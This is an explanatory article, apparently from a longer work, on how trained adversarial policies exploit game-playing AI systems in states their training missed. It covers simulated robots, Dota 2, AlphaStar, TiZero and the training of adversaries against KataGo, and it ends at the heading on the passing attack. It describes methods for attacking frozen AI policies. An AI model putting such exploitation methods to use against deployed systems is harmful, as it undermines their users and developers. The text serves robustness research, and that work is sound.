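# How opponents exploit amortized policies in situations their training never covered

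## What an amortized policy is and where its training leaves gaps

An amortized policy is a rule for choosing actions that does most of its computing during training, so that each later decision takes little computation. Examples include the networks that propose moves inside chess and Go programs, and many of the networks that control simulated robots and video game characters. Training can cover only some of the situations the policy will meet, and the policy may generalize badly to the rest. This matters most when an opponent can influence which situations come up, because the opponent can steer play towards those where the policy fails. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2023) describes opponents that did this to KataGo, a Go program much stronger than any human, even though those opponents lose to most amateurs.

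A state describes everything about the situation at one moment that affects what can happen next. In chess, that means the position of the pieces, whose turn it is, and a few facts about the past, such as whether a king has moved. In poker, a player sees only part of the state and has to act on the cards and bets in view. A policy assigns each state an action, or a probability for each available action. There are two quite different ways to compute that output.

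### Computing beforehand and computing on the spot

Beren Millidge, in *deconfusing direct vs amortised optimization*, distinguishes direct from amortized optimization. Direct optimization works out a response when the situation arises. The main example is search, which tries out possible continuations before choosing a move. A pure search program for chess needs only the rules and a very large amount of computing time, and with unlimited time it would find the best move. Amortized optimization fits a function to a large set of situations paired with good answers, and afterwards just evaluates the function. It is called amortized because the large amount of work needed to collect the answers and fit the function is spread over every later use.

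Training looks for the parameters φ that minimize E_D[L(a\*, f_φ(s))]. Here s is a state from the training data D, a\* is a good answer for that state, f_φ(s) is the function's output, L measures how far that output is from a\*, and E_D takes the average over the data. The gaps come from this averaging, because a state that D almost never contains adds almost nothing to the average, so training does little to correct errors there. *Iterative Amortized Policy Optimization*, by Marino, Piché and colleagues, applies the same description to the policy networks of reinforcement learning (learning from trial and reward), at least under two common forms of regularization, and notes that such direct mappings can give suboptimal answers.

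Chess offers a clear example of a policy that plays without search. In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) ran Stockfish 16, a chess engine that searches ahead, on positions from ten million human games, giving it 50 milliseconds for every legal move. This would take about 8,864 days on a single machine without parallel computing. They then trained a network of 270 million parameters to predict the engine's estimates. To play, the network scores each legal move once and picks the best, without examining any replies. It reached a rating of 2895 in fast games against humans on the site Lichess, which is grandmaster level, but 2299 against other programs there.

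Most strong game programs combine the two approaches. A policy network proposes moves, a value network estimates the chance of winning, and a search uses both. In the same paper, Ruoss and colleagues rated two such programs, AlphaZero and Leela Chess Zero, with and without their search. The ratings use the Elo scale, on which a lead of 400 points means an expected score of about ten to one.

| Program | Policy network alone | Value network alone | Networks with search (400 simulations) |
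|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | 1777 | 1992 | 2470 |
| Leela Chess Zero | 2292 | 2418 | 2858 |

Search adds at least 440 points in both rows. The networks still play good chess without it, so much of the skill is in the amortized part.

Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, built AlphaZero to learn chess, shogi and Go from nothing but the rules. One network does both jobs: for a state s it outputs a probability for each move and a value v, its estimate of the final result. The search then grows a tree of continuations, one position at a time. At each step down the tree, as Trudeau and Bowling (2023), in *Targeted Search Control in AlphaZero for Effective Policy Improvement*, set it out, the program follows the move a with the highest score

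Q(s,a) + c · P(s,a) · √N(s) / (1 + N(s,a)).

Q is the average value the search has found so far after playing the move, P is the network's probability for the move, N(s,a) is the number of times the search has tried it, N(s) is the number of times the search has passed through the state, and c is a constant. When the walk reaches a new position, the network evaluates it and the program averages that value into the Q of every move along the way. After a fixed number of walks, the program plays the move it tried most often. The amount of search is measured in visits, the number of continuations examined for one move.

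The network supplies everything in this formula except the counts, the constant, and the results of lines that reach the end of the game, which the rules settle. The search is therefore a poor independent check on the network. A low P keeps a move from getting visits, and a wrong v at the end of a line passes into the averages above it. AlphaZero was designed to depend heavily on its network. In chess it examined about 80,000 positions a second, compared with Stockfish's 70 million, and relied on the network to pick the ones worth examining.

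Search often corrects the policy network's mistakes. *Impartial Games* (2022) describes a chess position in which Leela's policy network at first ranks a wrong move highest, but search finds the winning line in less than a millisecond. *Responsible Emergent Multi-Agent Behavior* (2023) reports that a strong AlphaZero tic-tac-toe player does considerably worse when its network plays without search. But Trudeau and Bowling say that search improves on the network's own choice as long as the value estimates in the tree are accurate enough. That accuracy depends on which states came up in training.

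### What self-play visits

In self-play, an agent trains by playing against copies of itself. AlphaZero uses the same network and search to pick moves for both sides. From the positions in each finished game, the network learns to match the search's distribution over moves and to predict the final result. A better network improves the next round of searches, and this cycle repeats over millions of games.

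If the search rates a move as bad, both sides rarely play it, so the positions that follow are mostly missing from the training data. An opponent with a different style would play into those positions at once, and a weaker one might too. Trudeau and Bowling describe how standard AlphaZero keeps the range of positions narrow. Every game starts from the opening position. The program picks its first few moves at random, in proportion to how often the search visited them, and then always plays the most visited move. More randomness later in the game would widen the range, but it would also add weaker play to the training data, so designers keep the random phase short.

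The textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) lists the usual remedies in AlphaGo Zero, AlphaZero's predecessor: a very large number of games, look-ahead, and random noise on the move probabilities at the root of the search. Look-ahead improves coverage less than one might expect, because AlphaZero trains only on positions that occur in the game, not on those that the search merely considers.

Another remedy is to start training games from positions other than the usual opening. Trudeau and Bowling drew starting positions from an archive of earlier ones, and their program learned faster than AlphaZero in Connect Four and 9×9 Go. Tsai, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Regret-Guided Search Control for Efficient Learning in AlphaZero* that KataGo also begins some of its training games from varied or altered positions. Starting every game from an empty board therefore cannot explain KataGo's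 failures.

Tsai and colleagues restarted games from positions the program had misjudged. They measured misjudgement by what they call regret, the average squared gap between the search's evaluation and the actual result, taken from the position to the end of the game. They applied this method to a 9×9 Go model that had nearly finished ordinary training. Its win rate against KataGo rose from 69.3% to 78.2% over 40 further iterations, while ordinary self-play and uniform restarts brought no improvement. So the model still had correctable errors that ordinary self-play had stopped correcting. Regret can miss some errors, because it registers a mistake only when the result contradicts the evaluation. If both copies of the model overrate the same position and neither plays the refutation, the result may well agree with the mistaken evaluation.

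Coverage is how well the states visited in training include those an agent will meet later. An untrained region is a set of states that training visited rarely or never. The region has no sharp boundary and depends on the training run, so a position may be in one program's untrained region but not another's.

### New states, failed generalization and exploitable errors

A policy may still play well in situations its training never covered, and even where it plays badly, an opponent may not be able to win.

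Amortized policies routinely meet states they never saw in training, and novelty alone does not usually make them fail. In the test games that Ruoss and colleagues used, 14.7% of the positions also appeared in the training set, mostly from the first few moves. Nearly all the rest were new to the network, yet it played at grandmaster level against humans. In *Adversarial Policies* (2019), Gleave, Dennis and colleagues tested robot-control policies against opponents that moved at random or did not move at all. Such behavior was far outside the policies' training, but these opponents won less than 1% of the games in simulated sumo and in a blocking game, though they won up to 30 to 50% in a penalty shoot-out.

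Generalization can also fail without hurting a program's results. Tic-tac-toe has few enough legal states to check them all, and *Policy-Value Alignment and Robustness in Search-based Multi-Agent Learning* (2023) reports such a check on AlphaZero. The program played optimally against a perfect opponent, but its value estimates were wrong in states that training had rarely or never visited. In one of these states, the policy output picked a winning move while the value output predicted a loss.

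An opponent can exploit a policy's error only if it can bring about the state with its own legal moves, the error can change the result, and the opponent finds the continuation that makes it do so. The state need not be new to the policy. The chess network of Ruoss and colleagues has such a weakness because its input contains the current board and almost nothing of the game's history. Under the rules, a position that occurs three times is a draw, but the network cannot detect that a position is about to recur. Ruoss and colleagues added a check for the next move, but the program still cannot plan ahead to avoid a forced repetition. An opponent in a lost position might therefore escape with a draw even when the network evaluates the board correctly.

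Researchers studied how agents fail in unfamiliar states before they studied opponents who exploit those failures. *Measuring and Characterizing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Witty, Lee et al., 2018) tested agents, with no adversary trying to make them fail, on Amidar, an Atari game in which the player fills in line segments on a grid while avoiding enemies that move along fixed tracks. The paper sorted states into three groups: those an agent meets when it follows its own policy, those it could meet under some other policy, and those it could never meet. To produce reachable but unusual states, the researchers had an agent take 10 or 20 random actions mid-game or take over a game that a human or another agent had begun. They edited the game to produce the unreachable states.

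The agent overestimated the value of unusual states, whether or not they were reachable. Its performance fell most in the edited games. Filling in one segment before the start cut its reward by an order of magnitude in one example, and in many such games the player mostly stood still. The edited boards were not especially hard, since agents trained on boards with filled segments scored 77% of the ordinary agent's normal result, and agents trained with random starting places scored 90%. Widening the agent's experience with fifty random actions at the start of each training game nearly doubled its reward, both in games that humans had begun and in the edited games.

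This evidence is weaker for opponents than it first appears, because an opponent limited to legal moves cannot produce the unreachable states that caused the most dramatic failures in Amidar. Such an opponent could only exploit reachable states, where the failures were milder.

Millidge is fairly optimistic about failures of this kind. He argues that an amortized agent's behaviour outside its training data should stay close to its earlier behaviour, and that in theory one could characterize it before deployment. A reader commented on his post that nobody can quantify all the possible datasets outside the training distribution, so it is hard to say exactly how errors there will shrink. This objection is stronger when the agent faces an opponent, because an opponent looks for the state where the agent performs worst, and even an accurate forecast of average performance in unfamiliar states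 may be a poor guide to performance in that one.

### Adversary, victim and best response

The victim is the agent under attack, and the adversary is the opponent trained or chosen to beat it. They play a two-player zero-sum game, so whatever one wins, the other loses. The game's value is the average result a perfect player can guarantee against any opponent. The best response to a policy is the strategy that does best against it. A policy's exploitability is how much more the best response gains than it could against perfect play. Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020), in *Approximate Exploitability*, write the loss of a policy π as v\* − v(π, b(π)), where v\* is the value of the game for the player using π and b(π) is the best response to π.

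Exploitability can be calculated for rock-paper-scissors by counting a win as 1, a loss as −1 and a tie as 0. The game's value is 0 because a player who picks each option a third of the time averages 0 against anyone. If a player instead chooses rock 50% of the time and paper and scissors 25% each, an opponent who always plays paper wins half the rounds, loses a quarter and ties a quarter, averaging 0.50 − 0.25 = 0.25 points a round. Always playing rock averages 0.25 − 0.25 = 0, and always playing scissors averages 0.25 − 0.50 = −0.25. Paper is therefore the best response, and the player's exploitability is 0.25 points a round.

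The winning strategy here is itself easy to beat. Always playing paper loses every round to always playing scissors, so the exploiter has an exploitability of 1, four times that of its victim. Such a strategy is called an adversarial policy: it wins by provoking one victim's errors without playing well in general. As evidence of a real exploit, Wang and colleagues look for three results: the adversary beats the victim, the victim beats some ordinary player, and the ordinary player beats the adversary. Without that requirement, a Go program that was better only because it had trained for longer could count as an attack.

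Nobody can compute the best response in large games such as Go, which has around 10^170 decision points by the count that Timbers and colleagues cite. Researchers train an adversary instead, and what it wins is a lower bound on the victim's exploitability, since a better adversary may exist. Exploitability also doesn't measure how hard a weakness is to find. Timbers and colleagues give the example of two chess players, one who plays strongly but loses to a single clever line and one who resigns every game. Both are maximally exploitable, though the first is much harder to beat. Wang and colleagues therefore report the computing time their adversaries needed as well as the win rate. They expect self-play to have found the easy exploits already and trained the victim out of them.

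A policy's strength does not prove that it is safe from exploitation. *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games* (2026) defines superhuman play as beating humans or strong programs, and perfect play as choosing an optimal move from every legal state. A program can be superhuman because it plays well in the states that normally arise, yet fall short of perfect play in states that a normal opponent never enters.

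In the threat model that Wang and colleagues adapted from Gleave and colleagues, the adversary can make only legal moves. It cannot directly alter the board, the rules or the victim's input, the way someone attacking an image classifier might change pixels. It can query a copy of the victim on any position, but it cannot see the network's weights. Anyone who can buy or download the program has this kind of access. The adversary in Gleave and colleagues' original model had less access because it could only observe the victim's actions.

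The last assumption is that the victim no longer learns. Gleave and colleagues argue that this is realistic because developers of safety-critical systems normally validate a model and then freeze it, so that retraining cannot introduce new faults. If developers patch the victim and freeze it again, a new attack developed against the patched version is called an adaptive attack.

Freezing one side's policy turns a two-player game into a single-player one for the adversary, because the victim's replies become part of the environment, as predictable as the rules except for any randomness the victim uses. Ordinary reinforcement learning can then train the adversary on games against the frozen victim, a method called victim-play. The adversary may lose thousands of games while it searches for a weakness, and the victim learns nothing from winning them. If the victim also plays deterministically,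 a line that wins once will win again. Ruoss and colleagues had their chess network randomize its first five moves on Lichess to stop opponents from replaying a won game, but they still could not rule out that someone would find a weakness through enough repeated play.

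## Policies that act without search in simulated robots, Dota 2 and StarCraft II

In 2019, Gleave and colleagues trained adversaries against frozen victim networks that controlled simulated robots. Training each adversary took about eight hours on four processor cores. The victims acted without search, so nothing could correct a bad response before the robot carried it out.

### Simulated robots that fall over

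Trapit Bansal and colleagues built the games and trained the victims in 2018. In You Shall Not Pass, a humanoid runner tries to reach a finish line and a humanoid blocker tries to stop it. Kick and Defend is a penalty shoot-out between a kicker and a goalkeeper. In sumo, which has one version for humanoids and another for four-legged robots called ants, a robot wins if it is still standing when the other falls. Each network receives the positions and velocities of its own joints, the contact forces on them, and the positions of the opponent's joints.

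Bansal and colleagues trained the victims in pairs for 680 million to 1.36 billion time steps, with each side playing against randomly chosen older versions of the other. The adversary trained for 20 million time steps, less than 3% as many, against one frozen victim. Its only reward came at the end of each game, positive for a win and negative for a loss or a tie, so it had no incentive to play normally.

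In You Shall Not Pass, the adversary learned to drop to the ground in a contorted position and never stood up. The runner then fell over too, without being touched. The adversary won 86% of games this way, while a normal blocker won 47% against the same runner. The adversary in Kick and Defend also never stood up, and it beat the median victim more often than the best ordinary opponent did.

In humanoid sumo, a robot that falls loses at once, so the adversary could not lie down. It learned to kneel in the middle of the ring instead. One of the three victims fell over trying to tackle it in 88% of games. The adversary won only 62% and 45% of its games against the other two, less than ordinary opponents did. It also did badly in the version with ant robots.

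The 86% figure therefore comes from one victim in one game, and from the best of five adversaries trained against it. The sumo results also depend on a change to the rules. Bansal and colleagues counted a game as a tie if a robot fell before its opponent touched it, whereas Gleave and colleagues counted the fall as a loss. Some of the kneeling adversary's wins might have been ties under the rules the victims trained with.

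Gleave and colleagues ran two tests to find out why the victims fell. In the first, they hid the opponent's position from the victim by replacing that part of its input with fixed values typical of the start of a game. Against the normal blocker, the blinded runner did worse, as expected, and the blocker's win rate rose from 47% to 78%. But against the adversary, the blinded runner won 99% of games. The adversary had never physically blocked the runner, so the runner was safe once it stopped reacting to the adversary.

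The second test measured how unusual the victim's activations became, meaning the numbers its network computes between input and action. Gleave and colleagues recorded 128 of these numbers at each of 20,000 time steps while a victim played a normal opponent. They fitted a statistical model to the recordings and used it to estimate how likely the victim's activations were against other opponents. The activations were least likely against the adversary. Against other normal opponents, they were almost as likely as in fresh recordings against the original opponent, except in humanoid sumo, where they were as unlikely as against a robot moving at random.

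However, the randomly moving robot produced activations nearly as unusual as the adversary's, and it almost never beat the runner. The runner seems to cope with most of the unfamiliar positions an opponent could take, but the adversary's training found some exceptions.

A policy with a larger input may be more vulnerable to an adversary. An opponent controls 24 of the numbers a humanoid sumo wrestler receives and 15 of those an ant receives, and the attack worked much better on humanoids. Gleave and colleagues take this as support for the idea. But the two robots also have different bodies, and the four-legged ant may simply be harder to topple.

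Bansal and colleagues meant self-play to make these policies robust, but it missed the weakness. One possible reason is that self-play can settle on a pair of policies where neither side gains by changing its behaviour slightly, even though a very different policy would beat one of them. Training gives a blocker that already blocks fairly well no incentive to try lying down. Gleave and colleagues started each adversary from random settings, which probably put it far enough from the usual style of play to find a different strategy.

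Retraining the runner against the adversary alone cut the adversary's win rate from 87% to around 10%, but the runner lost its ability to play against a normal blocker. Retraining it against a mix of the adversary and normal opponents gave about the same protection and weakened its play against the normal blocker less, although that blocker's win rate still rose from 48% to 57%.

When Gleave and colleagues repeated the attack on both versions, the new adversaries won at least as often as the first one had, and they beat the original runner too. They won differently, by lying on the ground where the runner would trip over them. Gleave and colleagues saw some progress, because the retrained runner no longer fell over just from seeing an opponent on the ground. They expected training against a larger, constantly growing pool of opponents to help more. Developers of the Go program KataGo later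 tried repeated retraining on a much larger scale.

### Human players against the Dota 2 bots

The robot games were small research environments that nobody had spent years learning to play, whereas Dota 2 is a commercial video game with full-time professionals. Two teams of five each defend a base and try to destroy the other's, and each player controls one character, called a hero. Small computer-controlled units called creeps march towards the enemy base, and defensive towers stand in their way. OpenAI built a bot for one-against-one games, which it showed in 2017, and then a team of five bots called OpenAI Five. According to OpenAI, both learned entirely from self-play and used no search.

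OpenAI's *More on Dota 2* (2017) traces a loss by its one-against-one bot to an item purchase missing from the bot's training. In August 2017 the bot beat the professional player Pajkatt by two games to one. In the game he won, Pajkatt bought a magic wand, a healing item, unusually early, lured the bot into a fight and then healed himself. The bot was normally very good at judging who would win a fight, but it had never played against anyone with an early wand, because bots in training could only buy sets of items from a list of a few dozen, none of which included it. OpenAI added Pajkatt's choice to the list and kept training. Within three days the bot had beaten two other top players 10–0 and 6–0.

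One of those players, Sumail, called the bot unbeatable. OpenAI then set it up at The International, the game's annual championship, and let visitors try to beat it by any means. The visitors played more than 1,000 games and found three kinds of winning tactic.

The oddest way to beat the bot was to attract its creeps as soon as they appeared, deep in its own territory. A player who kept doing this ended up with dozens of creeps chasing him around the map while the bot's tower slowly wore down and fell. Other players bought two cheap items that made them faster than the bot at the start, used the extra speed to kill it early, and then needed only one more kill to win. A few very good players killed it in the opening by landing three to five attack spells in quick succession.

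Only some of this is evidence that the bot faced situations its training never covered. Leading a line of creeps around the map is pointless against a competent human, and copies of the bot would have had little reason to try it on each other. The early speed advantage, like Pajkatt's wand, depends on an unusual purchase. Landing the spells took skill, so a player who did it may simply have outplayed the bot.

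Self-play did find some traps. Two days after the Pajkatt match, OpenAI tested a new version of its bot that lost a lot of health in the opening. The developers nearly went back to the older version before they realized that the new one was luring the bots it trained against into attacking too eagerly. Further self-play taught the bots to counter the trick. In the meantime, OpenAI used the older bot for the opening and the new one for the rest of the game.

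OpenAI thought it could fix the three tactics in the same way as the wand, but it did not expect that approach to be enough for the full five-against-five game, where a bot would have to handle strange situations it had never met. OpenAI Five faced such a situation at a public match in August 2018, when the audience deliberately picked bad heroes for it in the third game of a best-of-three series. It had already won the series against a team that included four former or current professionals, but it lost this game (OpenAI, 2018). The loss is hard to interpret, since even a perfect player might lose with bad enough heroes.

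*Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) describes the final version of OpenAI's Dota 2 bots. Five copies of a network with about 159 million parameters each controlled one hero and chose an action roughly 20,000 times a game. During ten months of training, the current version played itself in 80% of the games and older versions in the other 20%. To prepare the bots for the range of strategies that humans might use, OpenAI also randomly varied the heroes and the items they bought. The bots could play only 17 of the game's 117 heroes, and OpenAI removed a few items from the game.

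In April 2019 OpenAI Five beat OG, the reigning world champions, two games to none. OpenAI (2019) then opened it to the public for a four-day event, the Arena, to learn whether people could reliably beat it. The company said it had known that its earlier one-against-one bot was exploitable, but did not know how exploitable OpenAI Five was. WIN.gg's *OpenAI bots defeat thousands of human teams in OpenAI Arena* reports that the bots did not learn during the event, so the human players faced a fixed policy.

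OpenAI Five played 3,193 teams in 7,257 games and won 99.4% of them. Berner and colleagues count the 3,140 games that the humans abandoned as wins for the bots. Many players quit as soon as they were losing, and some left right after hero selection. Without the abandoned games, the bots won 4,075 and lost 42, a win rate of 99.0%.

Twenty-nine teams shared the 42 human wins. Citing OpenAI's figures, GamesBeat's *OpenAI's Dota 2 bot defeated 99.4% of players in public matches* reports that it took 459 games before anyone won and that one team later won ten. That leaves 32 wins for the other 28 teams, so at most four of them could have won more than once. Ten wins by one team look more like a working strategy than luck. But the teams that won at least once still lost about three quarters of their games, so nobody seems to have found a strategy that worked nearly every time and that others could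 copy. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief technology officer, said that players had catalogued every weakness they could find and had not found the kind of easy exploit that works on hand-programmed bots.

The Arena is good evidence that OpenAI Five had no weakness as simple as the parade of creeps. It is much weaker evidence of what a trained adversary could have done, since the human teams had only four days and 7,257 games between them. Berner and colleagues also report that a second set of bots, which OpenAI trained from scratch with about a fifth of the original computing, beat the final version of OpenAI Five in more than 98% of games. That win rate puts a lower bound on OpenAI Five's exploitability.

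The best response to OpenAI Five must win at least as often as the second set of bots did, whereas two perfect players would each win half the time. OpenAI Five was therefore highly exploitable in the technical sense, in the same month that human teams were winning one finished game in a hundred against it. The second set of bots trained through self-play and won by playing better, so it was not an adversarial policy.

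### AlphaStar and its league of exploiters

StarCraft II is a strategy game in which players gather resources, build armies and fight in real time, each seeing only part of the map. DeepMind's AlphaStar played it, also choosing its actions without search. According to AI Impacts' *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans*, AlphaStar beat the professional player TLO five times in a row in December 2018 and did the same to MaNa, a higher-ranked professional, a week later. DeepMind announced these results in a live broadcast on January 24, 2019, during which MaNa played AlphaStar once more and won.

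In that game MaNa played a new agent that had to move a camera around as a human player does, whereas the earlier agents could take in the whole visible map at once. Packt Hub quotes DeepMind as saying that the new version was almost as strong in its internal ratings, but DeepMind had not tried it against a professional before the broadcast. *AlphaStar AI goes 10-1 against human pros in demonstration* (2019) describes how MaNa won. The agent built a large army of one type of unit, the Stalker. MaNa discovered this by scouting carefully and prepared an overpowering force of Immortals.

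This single game is weak evidence that a human found a weakness in an AI system, though people sometimes cite it as an example. A strong player found a counter to the agent's strategy, but the agent may have lacked training against that counter, or the camera may have made it worse at controlling its army.

DeepMind's later training method is more informative, because it treated exploitation as a problem to solve before anyone played the program. In ordinary self-play, an agent can learn to beat its latest opponent and forget how to beat an older one, especially in a game like rock-paper-scissors, where every strategy has a counter. AlphaStar's league was a growing collection of agents that had different jobs and trained at the same time. KDnuggets' *The Reinforcement-Learning Methods that Allow AlphaStar to Outcompete Almost All Human Players* (2019) sets out who played whom:

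| Type of agent | Whom it trains against | Can it restart from the human-trained agent? |
|---|---|---|
| Main agent | Itself and all frozen players in the league | No |
| Main exploiter | The main agents | Yes |
| League exploiter | All frozen players in the league | Yes |

Every agent began as a network trained on human games, and each periodically added a frozen copy of itself to the league. When a main exploiter found a way to beat the main agent, its frozen copy stayed in the league, so the main agent had to keep playing against that strategy. The exploiter could then return to its human-trained starting point and look for a new strategy. Restarting probably helps because an agent that continues from its last success is likely to find a variation on the same trick. Random starting points probably helped the adversaries trained by Gleave and colleagues for the same reason.

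In effect, the main exploiters bring victim-play into training. They only have to play well against the main agents, so they can lead those agents into states that two copies of a main agent, playing sensibly against each other, would never reach. Unlike the victims in the robot games, the main agents keep learning and can learn to handle these states. Gleave and colleagues end their paper with a similar proposal, which is to continually add new agents to the pool and let them train for a long time against a fixed opponent.

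Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues (2019) report in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* that AlphaStar reached Grandmaster level with all three of the game's races and ranked above 99.8% of officially ranked human players. These results measure its strength in online games against people, most of whom were presumably trying to play well, rather than its exploitability. In league training, the main agent can learn only about the weaknesses that the exploiters happen to find, and later research suggests that AlphaStar's exploiters could have found more. *A Robust and Opponent-Aware League Training Method for StarCraft II* describes exploiters that pursue specific goals and reports that they are much better at finding weaknesses in the main agent and in the league as a whole.

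### Finding weaknesses with partners and starting positions

All these games are zero-sum, so training an adversary to minimize the victim's reward also trains it to win. The same attack doesn't expose a victim's weaknesses in a cooperative game, where the players share a reward. An adversary trained to minimize its partner's reward can fail to do its part or get in the way. No policy could do well with such a partner, so the victim's low score isn't evidence of a weakness.

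*Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* (Lauffer, Shah and colleagues, 2025) solves this by requiring the adversary to be rational, meaning that its policy must be a best response to at least one policy a partner might have, though not necessarily the victim's. In a small example from the paper, one action makes both players lose a point whatever the other does. An ordinary adversary always picks that action, but the rationality requirement rules it out. The worst a rational adversary can do is choose an action that suits a different move from the one the victim made. The victim can guarantee itself an average of at least 0.5 against any rational partner by mixing its two moves evenly.

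Lauffer and colleagues train a network to satisfy this condition by adding a third agent, which they call a manipulator. The adversary plays a separate copy of the game with the manipulator and learns only to earn as much reward there as it can. The manipulator chooses its own behaviour so that the adversary, by learning to cooperate with it, picks up habits that fail with the victim. The method calculates how the adversary's next learning step will change its policy, checks how the changed policy scores with the victim, and adjusts the manipulator accordingly. After training, the researchers discard the manipulator and keep the adversary.

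An adversary trained only with a manipulator might also fail with the victim because it has never encountered the victim, and that failure would again prove little. Lauffer and colleagues therefore add a small amount of ordinary practice with the victim to the adversary's training.

They tested the method on Overcooked, a game in which two cooks prepare and serve dishes in a shared kitchen. In a small kitchen called the cramped room, a policy trained through self-play earned a reward of 240 with a copy of itself, but only 4.6 with the rational adversary. The policy had learned that the two cooks always move around each other clockwise, and the adversary went counterclockwise. Each waited for the other to get out of the way, so they served almost no dishes.

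The low scores alone would not establish that the victim had a weakness. Two older methods for finding incompatible strategies also produced pairs of agents that scored only 1.25 and 2 together in the same kitchen, because those agents stood in front of the plates so that their partner could not finish a dish. The 4.6 is better evidence of a weakness because the counterclockwise cook would do well with a partner who shared its habit. The weakness was also avoidable, since agents that Lauffer and colleagues trained with another version of their method earned 240 both with copies of themselves and with each other.

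In another experiment, a victim's apparent robustness depended heavily on the attack. Two agents that could not see each other collected coloured coins for a shared reward. A victim trained through self-play scored 0.98 in training and 0.96 against the rational adversary. Its score fell to 0.16 when Lauffer and colleagues used a different rational adversary, which searched for behaviour that another agent could handle well but the victim could not. A victim trained against this second kind of adversary scored slightly lower in training, at 0.93, but at least 0.84 under both attacks.

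One form of regret is the gap between what another agent achieves and what the victim achieves in the same situation, though Tsai and colleagues use the word in a different sense. Samvelyan, Paglieri and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Agent Diagnostics for Robustness via Illuminated Diversity*, had already used regret to look for weaknesses without training an opponent. Their method, MADRID, searches for starting positions from which a policy plays badly. They applied it to TiZero, a program that plays simulated football with eleven players a side and had trained for 45 days on a large computing cluster.

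A starting position consists of the places of the ball and of twenty outfield players. For each position θ, MADRID estimates

regret(θ) = V(R, T) − V(T, T),

where T is TiZero and R is a reference policy. V is 1 if the first-named side scores, −1 if it concedes and 0 if nobody scores within 128 time steps, a short stretch of a match that normally lasts 3,000. If the reference policy scores against TiZero from a position where TiZero would not have scored against itself, the regret is 1. The reference policies were 48 earlier versions of TiZero and three simple bots that come with the game.

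MADRID divides the pitch into 160 cells according to where the ball is and keeps one position for each combination of cell and reference policy. At every step it takes a stored position, moves the players and the ball slightly at random, and estimates the regret again. If the new position has higher regret than the one stored in its cell, it replaces it. Dividing the pitch this way forces MADRID to look for failures all over it, whereas a single adversary might learn one trick and repeat it.

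TiZero did slightly better than the reference policies in positions drawn at random. But a nominally weaker policy did better than TiZero in about 90% of the positions that MADRID kept after its search. As in the robot games, the policy handled unfamiliar situations reasonably well on average but failed in the ones that somebody had searched for.

TiZero made elementary mistakes such as passing to players who were clearly offside, shooting from narrow angles when it could have moved to a better place, and sometimes kicking the ball into its own goal. The reference policies avoided these mistakes from the same starting positions, so the positions were not hopeless. There is no such comparison for the game OpenAI Five lost with heroes the audience had picked, so that game may have been unwinnable from the start.

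The 90% figure needs some caution because Samvelyan and colleagues averaged only four repetitions for each estimate, in a game where the same shot can go in or miss. A search that keeps the highest estimates will keep some that are high by luck, so part of the measured regret is probably noise. MADRID can also place the players anywhere, so a real opponent might not be able to create some of these positions.

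One of TiZero's weaknesses does not depend on the starting position, because any opponent can slow down at any point in a match. TiZero's players always sprint, and they defend by blocking the attacker's path without trying to take the ball. In one example, three of them fail to stop an attacker who moves slowly past them and scores.

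## How opponents were trained to beat the Go program KataGo

KataGo searches before it moves, unlike the robots and the Dota 2 and StarCraft II bots. With enough search visits, it plays far better than any human. Wang and colleagues chose it because they expected it to be unusually hard to exploit. They trained two adversaries against it, and one won most of its games even when KataGo used ten million visits per move.

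### The rules of Go and the strength of KataGo

In Go, two players, Black and White, take turns placing stones on the intersections of a grid, normally 19 by 19. Stones of one colour that touch along the lines form a group, and the empty points next to a group are its liberties. A player who fills a group's last liberty captures the group and takes it off the board. Players may also pass, and two passes in a row end the game. Under area scoring, each side counts its stones on the board plus the empty points that only its own stones surround. White gets a bonus for moving second, 6.5 points in these experiments.

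Human players rarely capture every doomed group. At the end of the game, they agree which stones are dead, meaning unable to escape capture, and remove them before counting. KataGo played these games under rules for computers, which score the board automatically. Under these rules, a dead stone still counts for its owner unless it lies inside territory that the opponent could not lose even by passing every turn. A few dead stones can also stop the opponent from scoring a large empty area around them.

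David Wu published KataGo in 2019, and volunteers later supplied computing power to continue its training. KataGo learns through self-play much as AlphaZero does, but its network also learns to predict extra facts, such as who will own each point at the end of the game, which speeds up training. Wang and colleagues mainly attacked the strongest network that had a reliable rating at the time. They estimated that it had learned from about 57 million games and that its training would have taken one V100 graphics processor at least 15,881 days.

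Without search, this network plays about as well as one of the hundred best players in Europe. Wang and colleagues estimate that it becomes superhuman beyond 128 visits, and that at 512 visits it is more than 600 Elo points above the world's top-ranked human. They estimated these ratings from matches between different programs, assuming that a player who does well against one opponent will do correspondingly well against others. This is reasonable for players trying to play good Go, but it fails completely for the adversaries.

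### Training against a frozen network

Each adversary trained by playing against frozen KataGo networks, a method called victim-play. It had the same basic design as KataGo but a much smaller network, which needed about a fiftieth of the computation to evaluate a position. It learned only from positions on its own turns, because learning from KataGo's turns would have taught it to imitate KataGo.

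The adversary also needed a different tree search. In self-play, KataGo can predict its opponent's replies with its own network because the opponent is a copy of itself. The adversary plays against KataGo instead of a copy of itself, so Wang and colleagues had its search use KataGo's network to predict replies. On the adversary's turn, the search takes the move that scores highest by AlphaZero's formula, with P coming from the adversary's network. On KataGo's turn, it draws a move at random, using the probabilities from KataGo's policy network. The averages and counts in the formula include only finished games and positions where the adversary is to move. With this search, a move that any sensible opponent would refute can still get a high score if KataGo's network is unlikely to choose the refutation.

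This models KataGo without search almost exactly, but it underestimates KataGo with search. A more faithful version runs a new KataGo search every time the walk reaches the victim's turn, which multiplies the computation by the number of visits KataGo uses. Wang and colleagues trained both adversaries with the first version, which needs less computation, at 600 visits a move.

Both adversaries started from random weights. The threat model ruled out copying KataGo's weights, and a copy might have just become a stronger Go player without finding any particular weakness. But a random network loses almost every game against KataGo, so it learns little from who won. It could still learn from lost games because, like KataGo, it also trained to predict which player would own each point at the end.

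To make early wins more likely, Wang and colleagues trained the adversary against a curriculum of increasingly strong victims. KataGo's training history is public, so they could start with an old network and move to a newer one each time the adversary won more than half of its games. Once the adversary reached the newest network, they could also raise the victim's number of visits.

### The passing attack

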